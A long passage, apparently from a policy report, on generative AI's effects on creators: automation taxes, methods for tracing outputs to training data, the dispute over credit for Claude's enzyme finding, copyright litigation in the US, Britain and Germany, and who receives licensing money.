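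**Automation taxes** appeal to people who think the tax system already favours machines. In the translation example, the treasury collected £30 from the drafter's £100 wage. It collects £20 if the £80 saving becomes profit, and nothing if the saving goes to customers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that, after the 2017 tax cuts, the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at around 5 per cent. Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in 2017, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in 2025. Opponents reply that the tax would discourage improvements that make everybody richer, and that nobody can define what to tax, since a spellchecker replaces some labour just as a chatbot does. Raising taxes on profits generally, or cutting them on wages, would avoid the problem of definition.

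**Public ownership stakes** would let citizens share in profits without regulating how companies use AI. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies put shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value into a national fund each year, for distribution to every adult. A company worth $1.75 trillion would contribute about $44 billion a year, or roughly $165 for each American adult. That is very little for the photographers who lost £34,900, so the fund would have to cover many companies to offset much of such a loss. A government that owned part of an AI company would also have a financial reason to regulate it gently, and perhaps more influence over the answers the company's chatbot gives voters.

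### How far premise 3 holds

Generative AI has taken work from people in particular trades. Clients have bought machine translations and machine-made pictures instead of human ones, and translators and photographers report losses too large and consistent to dismiss, even after allowing generously for biased samples. Most of the evidence is against the claim that AI has already reduced employment across whole economies. It is still unclear whether AI is the main reason that young people struggle to enter occupations exposed to it. The payroll evidence makes this plausible, but the Danish evidence is a good reason not to be confident.

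Evidence for the second half is weaker at the national level, since nobody has shown that AI has moved a measurable part of national income from employees to owners. But the premise doesn't depend on such a large shift, only on the fact that somebody gets the £80, and competition, contracts and tax law largely determine who. A Hollywood writer and a freelance illustrator can face equally capable software in the same year, but the writer has a contract that limits how a client may use it.

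## Whether an output can be traced to the works behind it

According to premise 4 of the argument in steps, somebody decides whether the people behind the training data get credit or payment. Some researchers hope to reduce disputes over this by measuring how much each work contributed to an answer or a picture. Nobody has a method that works for a large commercial model, and it's doubtful that even a perfect one would settle who should be paid.

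### Three things called attribution

When a user asks a chatbot how to prune an old apple tree, it may search the web, use a gardening page to write its answer and add a link to that page. People call this attribution, and the study of election answers counted citations of this kind. But the link only records what the software looked up after the question arrived. It leaves out whatever the model learned in training, which may account for most of the answer.

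Matching software compares a finished answer with the training data and finds passages that appear in both. Causal estimation calculates roughly how much less likely the answer would have been if a particular item had been missing from the training data. "Training-data attribution" usually means causal estimation.

Creators need different kinds of tracing. The owner of a gardening site that depends on visitors mainly wants a link, while a novelist can use a match as evidence if a chatbot reproduces a chapter word for word. The broader complaint, made by CISAC among others, is that AI products depend on human work that nobody paid for, which is a claim about cause. An illustrator's drawings may have helped teach a model to draw wet fur, even if none of the illustrator's foxes appear in its pictures.

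### Finding matching text

The best-known matching tool is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It works with the OLMo language models of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute that publishes its models' training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, totalling 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all the training data for every answer would take far too long, so the team sorted it beforehand. Their index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each position in an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the data. It keeps the longer and rarer runs and fetches up to ten documents for each run. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare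 ones more weight. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around four and a half seconds.

In one demonstration, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is best known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*. If a match led to a payment, the money could plausibly go to the fan, the screenwriters or Tolkien's estate, and the match doesn't show whose text the model learned the phrase from. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it.

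Small changes to the wording can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variable and function names had been changed. It beat a rival method on very short snippets. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, where a changed name was more likely to interrupt the match, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

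### Memorised books and pictures

Matching an output to its source works well when the model has memorised that source. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The amount memorised varied a lot between books and between models, so neither the claim that a model contains the books nor the claim that it only learned patterns is true in general. Long parts of some books were easy to extract from Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

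*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed one doesn't imply that the model hasn't memorised the text. A publisher can therefore use these tests to prove its case with one good example, but a company can't use them to clear itself.

Output is easiest to attribute when the model has memorised a passage. A run of 200 words from a particular novel almost never arises by chance, so attributing it requires no estimation. The model may have learned the passage from the novel itself or from fans who quoted it on their websites, but the author is the same either way.

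*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes image models that tended to memorise pictures repeated many times in their training data and to generalise from the rest. Memorisation therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the developers removed duplicates, and is weak evidence of which artists influenced the model most.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) covers a case halfway between copying and learning. The tests used prompts that earlier research had linked to memorised images in Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator, and recovered 164 distinct source images, mostly product photographs from a flooring company. Compared pixel by pixel, none of the new pictures was a close copy of its supposed source, but as a group they were closer to the 164 originals than chance would explain. The model seems to have learned a template that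 the photographs share. If forty photographers had taken them, each could reasonably claim part of the template.

Style and general skill are harder still to trace. Thousands of illustrators use loose watercolour washes, many of them having learned the technique from one another, and no particular set of pixels identifies it. A model's ability to write a clear paragraph presumably comes from millions of clear paragraphs. Matching finds nothing useful in these cases, so creators who want payment need an estimate of how much their work influenced the output.

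### Estimating cause

The obvious way to learn what a work contributed is to train the model again without it and compare the two models, a test called leave-one-out. Testing every work in a set of 3.2 billion documents would take 3.2 billion extra training runs. Even one comparison can mislead, because randomness in training means that two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The effect of a single poem may be smaller than that difference.

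Influence functions avoid the retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. The estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

where $z$ is a training item, $z'$ is the output and $\theta^*$ stands for the model's weights at the end of training. $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, so an output with a low loss is one that the model finds likely.

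The two terms with $\nabla_\theta$ are gradients, which list how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of how those rates change as the weights move, averaged over all the training data. A single item can hardly shift a weight that the rest of the data hold firmly in place, and multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, allows for this. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient.

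The result is the rate at which the output's loss changes as the training item gets more weight. A negative number means the item made the output more likely. To get the effect of removing the item, researchers reverse the sign.

A simple example is a model with a single weight, which learns only the average price of 100 paintings. That average is 7 (in hundreds of pounds), and the model's loss is half the squared error. One of the paintings cost 16, and we want to know how much it helped the model to predict a price of 9.

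The gradients are $7 - 9 = -2$ for the output and $7 - 16 = -9$ for the training item, and the Hessian is 1. The influence is $-(-2)(1)(-9) = -18$, so including the expensive painting lowered the loss. Removing it takes away a hundredth of the total weight, which should raise the loss by 0.18. Actually removing the painting and recalculating the average raises the loss by 0.186.

The estimate is close because the loss here is a smooth bowl and the model is exactly at the bottom. Both assumptions fail for language models, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the loss surface can curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also too large to invert, since a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries.

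Researchers therefore use methods that need less computation. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar builds a rough substitute for the Hessian from the gradients of the training items and the outputs. K-FAC splits the Hessian into much smaller tables, layer by layer, and should in theory be the most faithful of the three.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards an output and slightly away from it, then look for the training items whose losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods and say their method can trace style as well as facts, but they still call the underlying task an open problem.

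### What the tests found

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested these estimates on cases where they knew the answer. They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that the full model got right and the matching model got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made the difference in those cases, so a good method should identify them.

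The methods found the right training examples only some of the time. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring items contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although a plain word search with BM25 found the right sentences every time. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best result was 35 per cent. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

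Some of these apparent misses may have influenced the model. "The boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn how "himself" works. For a model trained on Wikipedia, most of the influential items for a fact mentioned only one of the two names in it, and Sindlinger and colleagues think this is partly because models learn which names are common. When they deleted the sentences that most obviously supported the facts, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. So the journalist who reported a fact may not have written the page a model learned it from, and a payment for influence would be based on the page.

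Other misses come from faults in the method. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." scored highly, apparently because the researchers had scaled all the scores to stop a few items with unusually large gradients from dominating. The scaling also gave extra weight to a single name in a very short text. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair compensation.

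Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well methods for tracing outputs to training documents work when many documents teach the same thing. They trained a small language model further on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When each fact had a single document, TRAK, a popular fast method, ranked the right one first about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than a tenth of them in its top 50. A version of K-FAC fell from 70 per cent to 45. BM25, a keyword search method, stayed accurate throughout because the invented names were easy to search for.

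Most of the problem could be fixed. Only a few tokens in each document carried the fact, and the methods averaged them with all the others. Yu and colleagues counted only the highest-scoring tokens and changed the loss so that it no longer ignored tokens the model predicted confidently. The share of the right documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is encouraging for tracing outputs to their sources, but the tests used small sets of made-up facts. Finding the documents that taught a model "f2 always returns v2" is very different from finding the painters whose work taught it to handle light.

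*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that estimates of a training item's influence can correspond only weakly to what happens when the item is removed or its weight is changed.

### Dividing the money between two works

Even if all these problems were solved and we could measure the value of any model exactly, works that can substitute for each other would still pose a difficulty.

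For example, a model trained on one collection of landscape photographs, A, might be worth 60, one trained on another collection, B, might also be worth 60, and one trained on both might be worth 80. Leave-one-out credits each collection with the value lost when it is removed from the training data, which is 20 for A and 20 for B. The remaining 40 is not credited to either collection.

The missing 40 is the value of what the collections have in common. Either could teach the model what a mountain looks like, so the model still learns that when one is removed, and each photographer gets credit only for what the other's collection lacks. If the collections were perfect substitutes and the model were worth 60 with either or both, leave-one-out would credit both photographers with nothing. With thousands of landscape photographers, it would put almost everyone's contribution near zero, even though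 the model would be useless if all their work were removed.

The Shapley value, named after the American game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by imagining that the works arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds. If A arrives first it adds 60, and if it arrives second it adds 20, so its value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(60 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(80 - 60) = 40$$

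B also gets 40, which accounts for the whole 80. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying copyright owners in this way for each generated work. The value of a set of works is how likely a model trained on them is to produce the generated work. An artist would earn more from a generated picture if adding their work to many different combinations of other works made the model more likely to produce that picture.

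Computing Shapley values is impractical for large numbers of people. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) notes that the computation grows factorially with the number of contributors. Even with more efficient ways to organise the sum, ten contributors require the values of 1,024 combinations and thirty require about a billion, and in principle each combination requires training a separate model.

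Photographer B can also game the division by submitting the same collection twice under two names. The model is no better, but there are now three contributors, and working through the orders again gives A 33.3 and B a total of 46.7 across the two names. In a payment system, somebody would have to detect duplicates and decide how similar two photographs of the Matterhorn may be before they count as one.

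The formula divides money only among the contributors we choose to include. The company that built the model might reasonably ask to be one of them, since it did the training. If we add the company as a third contributor without which the model is worth nothing, it gets 46.7 and the photographers' shares fall from 40 to 16.7 each. We can't settle by measurement whether to include the company, so that choice is political in the power sense, however good the software becomes.

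The choice of attribution method can also affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An AI company and an authors' society could each hire an expert who uses a respectable method, yet arrive at very different royalties.

### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

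A dispute in September 2026 concerned credit rather than money. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced on 23 September that its model had found a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours and noticed a long array of repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a famous gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

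Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him as calling the two results "essentially the same finding". He worried that Anthropic had trained later versions of the model on his team's information, but he said he couldn't prove it and didn't accuse the company of taking the information deliberately. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's announcement had understated how much people guided the search.

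Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported this statement and Mestre's concerns in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026).

Comparing the two findings can't settle who is right. There are countless ways to describe a sunset, so two people who write the same paragraph about one probably didn't do so independently. But two people who look carefully at the same viral genome ought to find the same repeats, so similar findings in biology are weak evidence of copying. Other specialists also knew of these systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes,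 telling *The New York Times* that "Many of us know about these systems."

The useful evidence is in records that outsiders don't have. Anthropic could search its training data for phrases from Mestre's drafts, including "jumbotrons", his team's nickname for the enzymes. A match would contradict the company's statement, and finding none would support it, though the search could miss a paraphrase. The instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents would help test Mestre's other suspicion, about human guidance. Even if the drafts were in the training data, someone would still have to show that they influenced the result, since the agents were searching a database that contained the pattern anyway.

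### Which payment schemes are feasible now

Developers could already run several payment schemes without estimating how much each work influenced the model. A chatbot's operator can log every page that the software looks up and pay its publisher a fee. A developer can buy a licence for a whole archive at a flat price, or pay a fixed sum for each work in the training data. These schemes need a contract and an accurate list of what went into the model, and OLMo's openness shows that a developer can publish such a list. The drawback is that a flat fee pays the same for a book that shaped thousands of answers as for one that had no effect, unless the parties negotiate different prices.

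A developer could also pay for reproduced passages if it indexed its training data, as the OLMo team did. Searching the index would find long copies but miss most paraphrases and translations. The many creators whose work the model learned from but didn't memorise would receive nothing.

Shapley payments are realistic for small groups. If eight composers supplied all the extra music for fine-tuning one model, a company could train the 256 versions it needed, provided each run was cheap. For a large model, the contributors would have to be big blocks, such as whole publishers' catalogues, and the values would be approximate. Each publisher would then have to divide its share among its authors by a cruder rule, such as sales. Blocks may also suit influence estimates, because Sindlinger and colleagues found that the relevant group of sentences usually had a higher average score even where the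 individual rankings were poor.

No developer today can offer an accurate royalty on each output, divided among everyone whose work contributed to it in proportion to their influence. Estimates of influence are too unreliable for individual works, and style is the hardest thing to trace. Creators also couldn't check the payments, because they have no access to the training data or the weights of most commercial models. Creators who insist on exact royalties before accepting any payment, and companies that say they can't pay anyone until the measurement is exact, will wait a long time, though the simpler schemes are available to both.

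## Consent, credit and payment for creators

Developers could already pay creators a flat fee, or a fee for each page a chatbot looks up, without measuring how much each creator's work influenced a model. Few developers have to, because courts and parliaments are still arguing about whether training requires permission. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed 97 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies in late March 2026.

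### Permission, credit and money

Artists, writers and publishers want AI companies to ask before training on their work, to credit them, and to pay them. People often make these demands together, but a policy can meet one without meeting the others.

| Arrangement | Permission | Credit | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot links to the page it looked up | No | Yes | Only from visitors who follow the link |
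| Owners can opt out of training | Only for those who know how to object | No | No |
| A government taxes AI companies and shares the money among creators | No | No | Yes |
| A publisher licenses its whole archive | From the publisher | Rarely | To the publisher |
| A writer uses a Creative Commons attribution licence | Yes, in advance | Yes | No |

Creators also differ over whether consent, credit or payment matters most. Payment will not satisfy a novelist who objects to AI on principle. Wikipedia's volunteer writers already let anyone who credits them reuse their work, and they don't expect a fee. An illustrator who is behind on the rent might happily give up credit for money.

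Credit has the weakest legal backing of the three, at least in the United States, where most writers have no general right to be named. The closest protection is a law against removing copyright information, such as titles and authors' names, from a work. Raw Story (2026), a progressive news site, says that OpenAI removed this information from thousands of the site's articles when it extracted their text for training. A lower court had dismissed the site's lawsuit, but on 4 December 2026 a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, revived it. The judges decided only that the publisher had plausibly established its right to sue and should have a chance to amend its complaint. Even if Raw Story wins, the law would penalize OpenAI for deleting reporters' names from files but would not require ChatGPT to name them in its answers.

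### The case that training needs no permission

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not facts, ideas or styles. Someone who reads a thousand detective novels will notice that the detective usually explains the crime near the end, and may use that pattern in a new novel without asking anyone. Some argue that a model does much the same, because it keeps statistical patterns and not the books themselves.

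Training involves copying, since a computer can't analyse a text without making a copy of it. But courts have allowed copying of this kind before. Google scanned millions of library books without asking their authors so that people could search them, and in 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that this was lawful. The law professor Matthew Sag calls such copying "non-expressive use", because the software does not ordinarily pass the author's expression on to the public. Search engines and plagiarism detectors also copy text in this way.

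AI training also uses articles for a different purpose. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the *New York Times* case, argues that people write articles to entertain or educate readers, while a developer copies them to build a tool that can edit an email or translate a letter. Nobody thinks Joan Didion owed Hemingway money each time she published a book, although she studied his sentences when she was young by copying his stories on a typewriter. According to Sag, the statement also mentions her example.

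The final argument for training without asking creators first is public benefit. The American constitution gives Congress power over copyright to promote the progress of science, so rewarding authors is a means to that end. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists medical research and help with everyday tasks among the benefits of the company's models. Asking everybody first would also be impractical. Sag notes that collecting societies can handle millions of songs, but doubts that licensing could cover billions of web pages.

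### The case that it does

The argument against training without permission starts with the copying. The law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and a company that trains on a novel reproduces all of it, sometimes from a pirate site. On this view, the rules for students who copy to learn, as Joan Didion did when she typed out a few Hemingway stories, never had to cover a company that copies, for profit, a large part of everything ever published.

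Creators also doubt that a model learns only facts and patterns that nobody owns. Developers want well-written prose, not just factual sources such as timetables and telephone directories, because the model learns from it how to express things well. In a brief supporting the newspapers, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, denies that training is transformative, the legal term for a use with a new purpose or character. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision that licensing Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing the Lynn Goldsmith photograph on which it was based. An article about a flood and a chatbot's answer about it arguably have the same purpose too.

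Suppose a romance novelist's new book appears in an online shop beside ten thousand machine-written romances, and her sales collapse even though none of them copies a line of hers. Lawyers call this market dilution. Defenders of training reply that copyright protects an author from substitutes for her book, not from rivals in her genre, and that Didion's books competed with Hemingway's too. That is a good reply to the claim that any one rival has wronged her, but a weaker reply to the complaint about scale, because Didion could write only so many books. Under the American copyright statute, judges must consider how a use affects the market for the original, but the statute doesn't specify whether the harm must come from copies.

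The last complaint is that nobody negotiated with creators. A photographer who put pictures online in 2010 agreed to let people look at them, but could not have set terms for AI training, which hardly anyone imagined then. Companies answer that copyright never gave owners control over every new use. For example, a reviewer may quote a novel without permission, even in a review that ruins its sales.

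Publishers now have a stronger reply, because AI companies are buying licences and free copying therefore costs publishers real fees. In 1994 the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The reasoning looks circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the company owed one, but the court counted the fees because publishers had a workable system for selling that permission. The *New York Times* case is in the same circuit, so each licence an AI company signs may make it slightly harder to argue that licences are impossible.

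The two sides agree on some extreme cases. Sag, who wants training to be lawful, imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new Harry Potter stories. He thinks it would be artificial to judge the training without looking at the output, and criticises the Department of Justice for separating the two too sharply.

### What American courts have decided

American law has no rule specific to AI training, so judges apply fair use, a doctrine that excuses some copying. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market. The first and last usually matter most.

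In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) considered the ruling nuanced. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so he did not rule on that situation. No higher court reviewed the decision, because the parties settled.

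On 20 July 2026 a judge gave final approval to the settlement, under which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of the more than 482,000 books it covers (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too large (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026). The pirated library held some seven million copies, but the settlement excluded, among others, books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time.

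The $3,000 Anthropic paid per book is a poor guide to what a book is worth for training, because the company was paying to avoid a trial about piracy. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work if the copying was wilful, so Anthropic risked a bill of about $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement gave it no licence to train on the same books in future, and a rival that bought and scanned second-hand copies could rely on Alsup's reasoning and pay the authors nothing.

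In **Kadrey v. Meta**, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district held that Meta's training on the books of 13 authors was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it. He thought, however, that market dilution could make this kind of training unlawful in many other cases. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarises the decision as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of the authors' "poor lawyering". Chhabria's comments on dilution are not binding because they did not decide the case, and Meta's victory covers only those 13 authors.

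The two judges agreed about the purpose of training but disagreed about the market. Lee (2025), a law professor who thinks that training can be fair use, told a Senate committee that the question had sharply divided federal judges. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, but Contreras listed no such appeal at the end of July. The question of how Meta obtained the books is still open. The first trial in the related cases, in a suit brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to start on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

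In **Thomson Reuters v. Ross**, the first appeal ruling on AI training and fair use, the company that did the training lost. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using headnotes from Thomson Reuters's research service, Westlaw, as the questions. A headnote is a short summary of a point of law in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material for a very similar purpose.

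Ross's search engine returned passages from judges' opinions, which have no copyright, and never showed anyone a headnote. So the ruling is a problem for the view that training is fair whenever the software doesn't show users the expression it was trained on. The ruling's reach is still uncertain. Jahner (2026) explains in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's software was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two companies competed more directly than a chatbot and a novelist do. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware and Pennsylvania but not New York or California.

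*The New York Times v. OpenAI* is the largest of these disputes and is still undecided. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein is now handling the case alongside similar ones. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million. If each qualified separately for the $750 minimum, damages would total $8.1 billion. By early November, Stein had both sides' fair use arguments but had not ruled. The publishers told him that the companies want to be able to copy whole articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

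How OpenAI got the articles may matter here, as it did for Anthropic. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported in September that newly unsealed material could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but not the way the chatbot fetches web pages and reproduces them in answers. Stein could make the same distinction. Newspapers might benefit more from winning on retrieval than on training, since an answer containing today's news competes with the paper far more directly than a model trained on last year's.

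### Two European rulings

Europe has no general fair use doctrine, so its courts ask whether a specific exception covers the copying. In November 2025, a British and a German court, ruling a week apart, disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on, a question American judges have mostly avoided.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the picture generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't prove that the training had taken place in Britain. It also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model did not store the photographs, but she later allowed Getty to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow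 point about its trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put a Getty watermark on their pictures. Whether training in Britain without permission would be lawful remains open.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich regional court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. European law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, but the judges decided that memorising goes beyond analysis. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output. The ruling was open to appeal and did not settle whether training is lawful when the model memorises nothing.

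The rulings differ partly because of the evidence. Models memorise some works and not others, so a court that hears about famous song lyrics may reasonably reach a different conclusion from one that hears about millions of stock photographs. But the Munich ruling does not help a songwriter whose lyrics the model was trained on but cannot reproduce.

### Opting out, and a list of websites

The European Union has gone further than the United States in legislating. Its 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has suitably reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting those reservations and to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

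An opt-out is a weak form of permission, because silence counts as consent. It also works better for people who control a website, since a photographer whose pictures appear in a magazine's online archive can't edit the magazine's robots.txt file to block AI crawlers. Someone who objects in 2026 may also find that companies trained on the work in 2022.

The summaries are less detailed than creators wanted. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, a large developer must name its main data sets and the top 10 per cent of web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies face a lighter rule. The list may well include a newspaper's website but probably not a small poetry magazine's, and creators can't use it to find out which works the developer took from a site. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has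 been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

The summaries alone do not meet creators' demands for consent, credit or payment. They are useful because creators must know who used their work before they can refuse permission or ask for credit or payment. In the Getty case, for example, much depended on facts that only the developer had.

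### The British government changes its mind

In December 2024 the British government proposed a system similar to the European one, with a copyright exception for AI training, an opt-out for copyright owners and more transparency about the material developers had used. It hoped to satisfy both the technology and creative industries. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded. Of those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. Because this was a consultation rather than an opinion poll, the figures mostly reflect how well creators organised.

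Creators also organised well in Parliament. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, with support from Elton John and Paul McCartney. The House of Commons removed the amendments each time. The final act instead required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report. In the report, published in March 2026, ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

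The Getty case shows that any rule Parliament adopts on AI training would have limited reach. A company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, unless the courts or Parliament decide that importing a model is itself a use of the works it was trained on.

### Who receives the licence money

Some companies pay for large, well-kept collections without waiting for the law, at reported prices that vary widely. *The Wall Street Journal* valued News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's 2025 agreement with *The New York Times* at $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay about $60 million a year for access to Reddit. Reddit did not share that money with the millions of people who had written the posts for free.

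Whether writers get a share of AI licensing fees depends on their contracts, most of which they signed before generative AI existed. Staff journalists usually don't own what they write, so the fee goes to their employer. The French newspaper *Le Monde*, however, promised its journalists a quarter of its AI income. Academic authors often sign their copyright over to a publisher. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI companies in 2024, and some of its authors complained that they had learned of the first deal from the news.

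Book authors have done somewhat better. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered to license selected non-fiction titles to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a book. Authors could refuse, and those who agreed would receive half. The standard split for ordinary trade books under the Anthropic settlement is also equal, so a typical author might expect about $1,500 before legal costs. Most writers would welcome either sum, but these are one-off payments and would not replace a translator's lost commissions.

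Almost everyone else is outside the market. Sag argues that the widely reported deals cover a tiny fraction of the data that the leading models use. Some arithmetic shows why this is hard to change. At a dollar each, the 3.2 billion documents behind the OLMo model would cost $3.2 billion, several times what it costs to develop a leading system, and a blogger with 200 posts would receive $200. At a tenth of a cent each, the total would be $3.2 million, which any large company could pay, but the blogger would receive 20 cents, less than the cost of the bank transfer.

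Collecting societies usually handle payments this small. The Swedish music society STIM launched a licence for AI companies in September 2025, and GEMA went to court partly to get companies to buy licences. A society can bargain for thousands of people at once and pay them by a rough formula. This works best where a society already exists and knows who its members are, as in music, whereas nobody has a membership list for people who write forum posts.

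### Would stronger copyright help the biggest firms?

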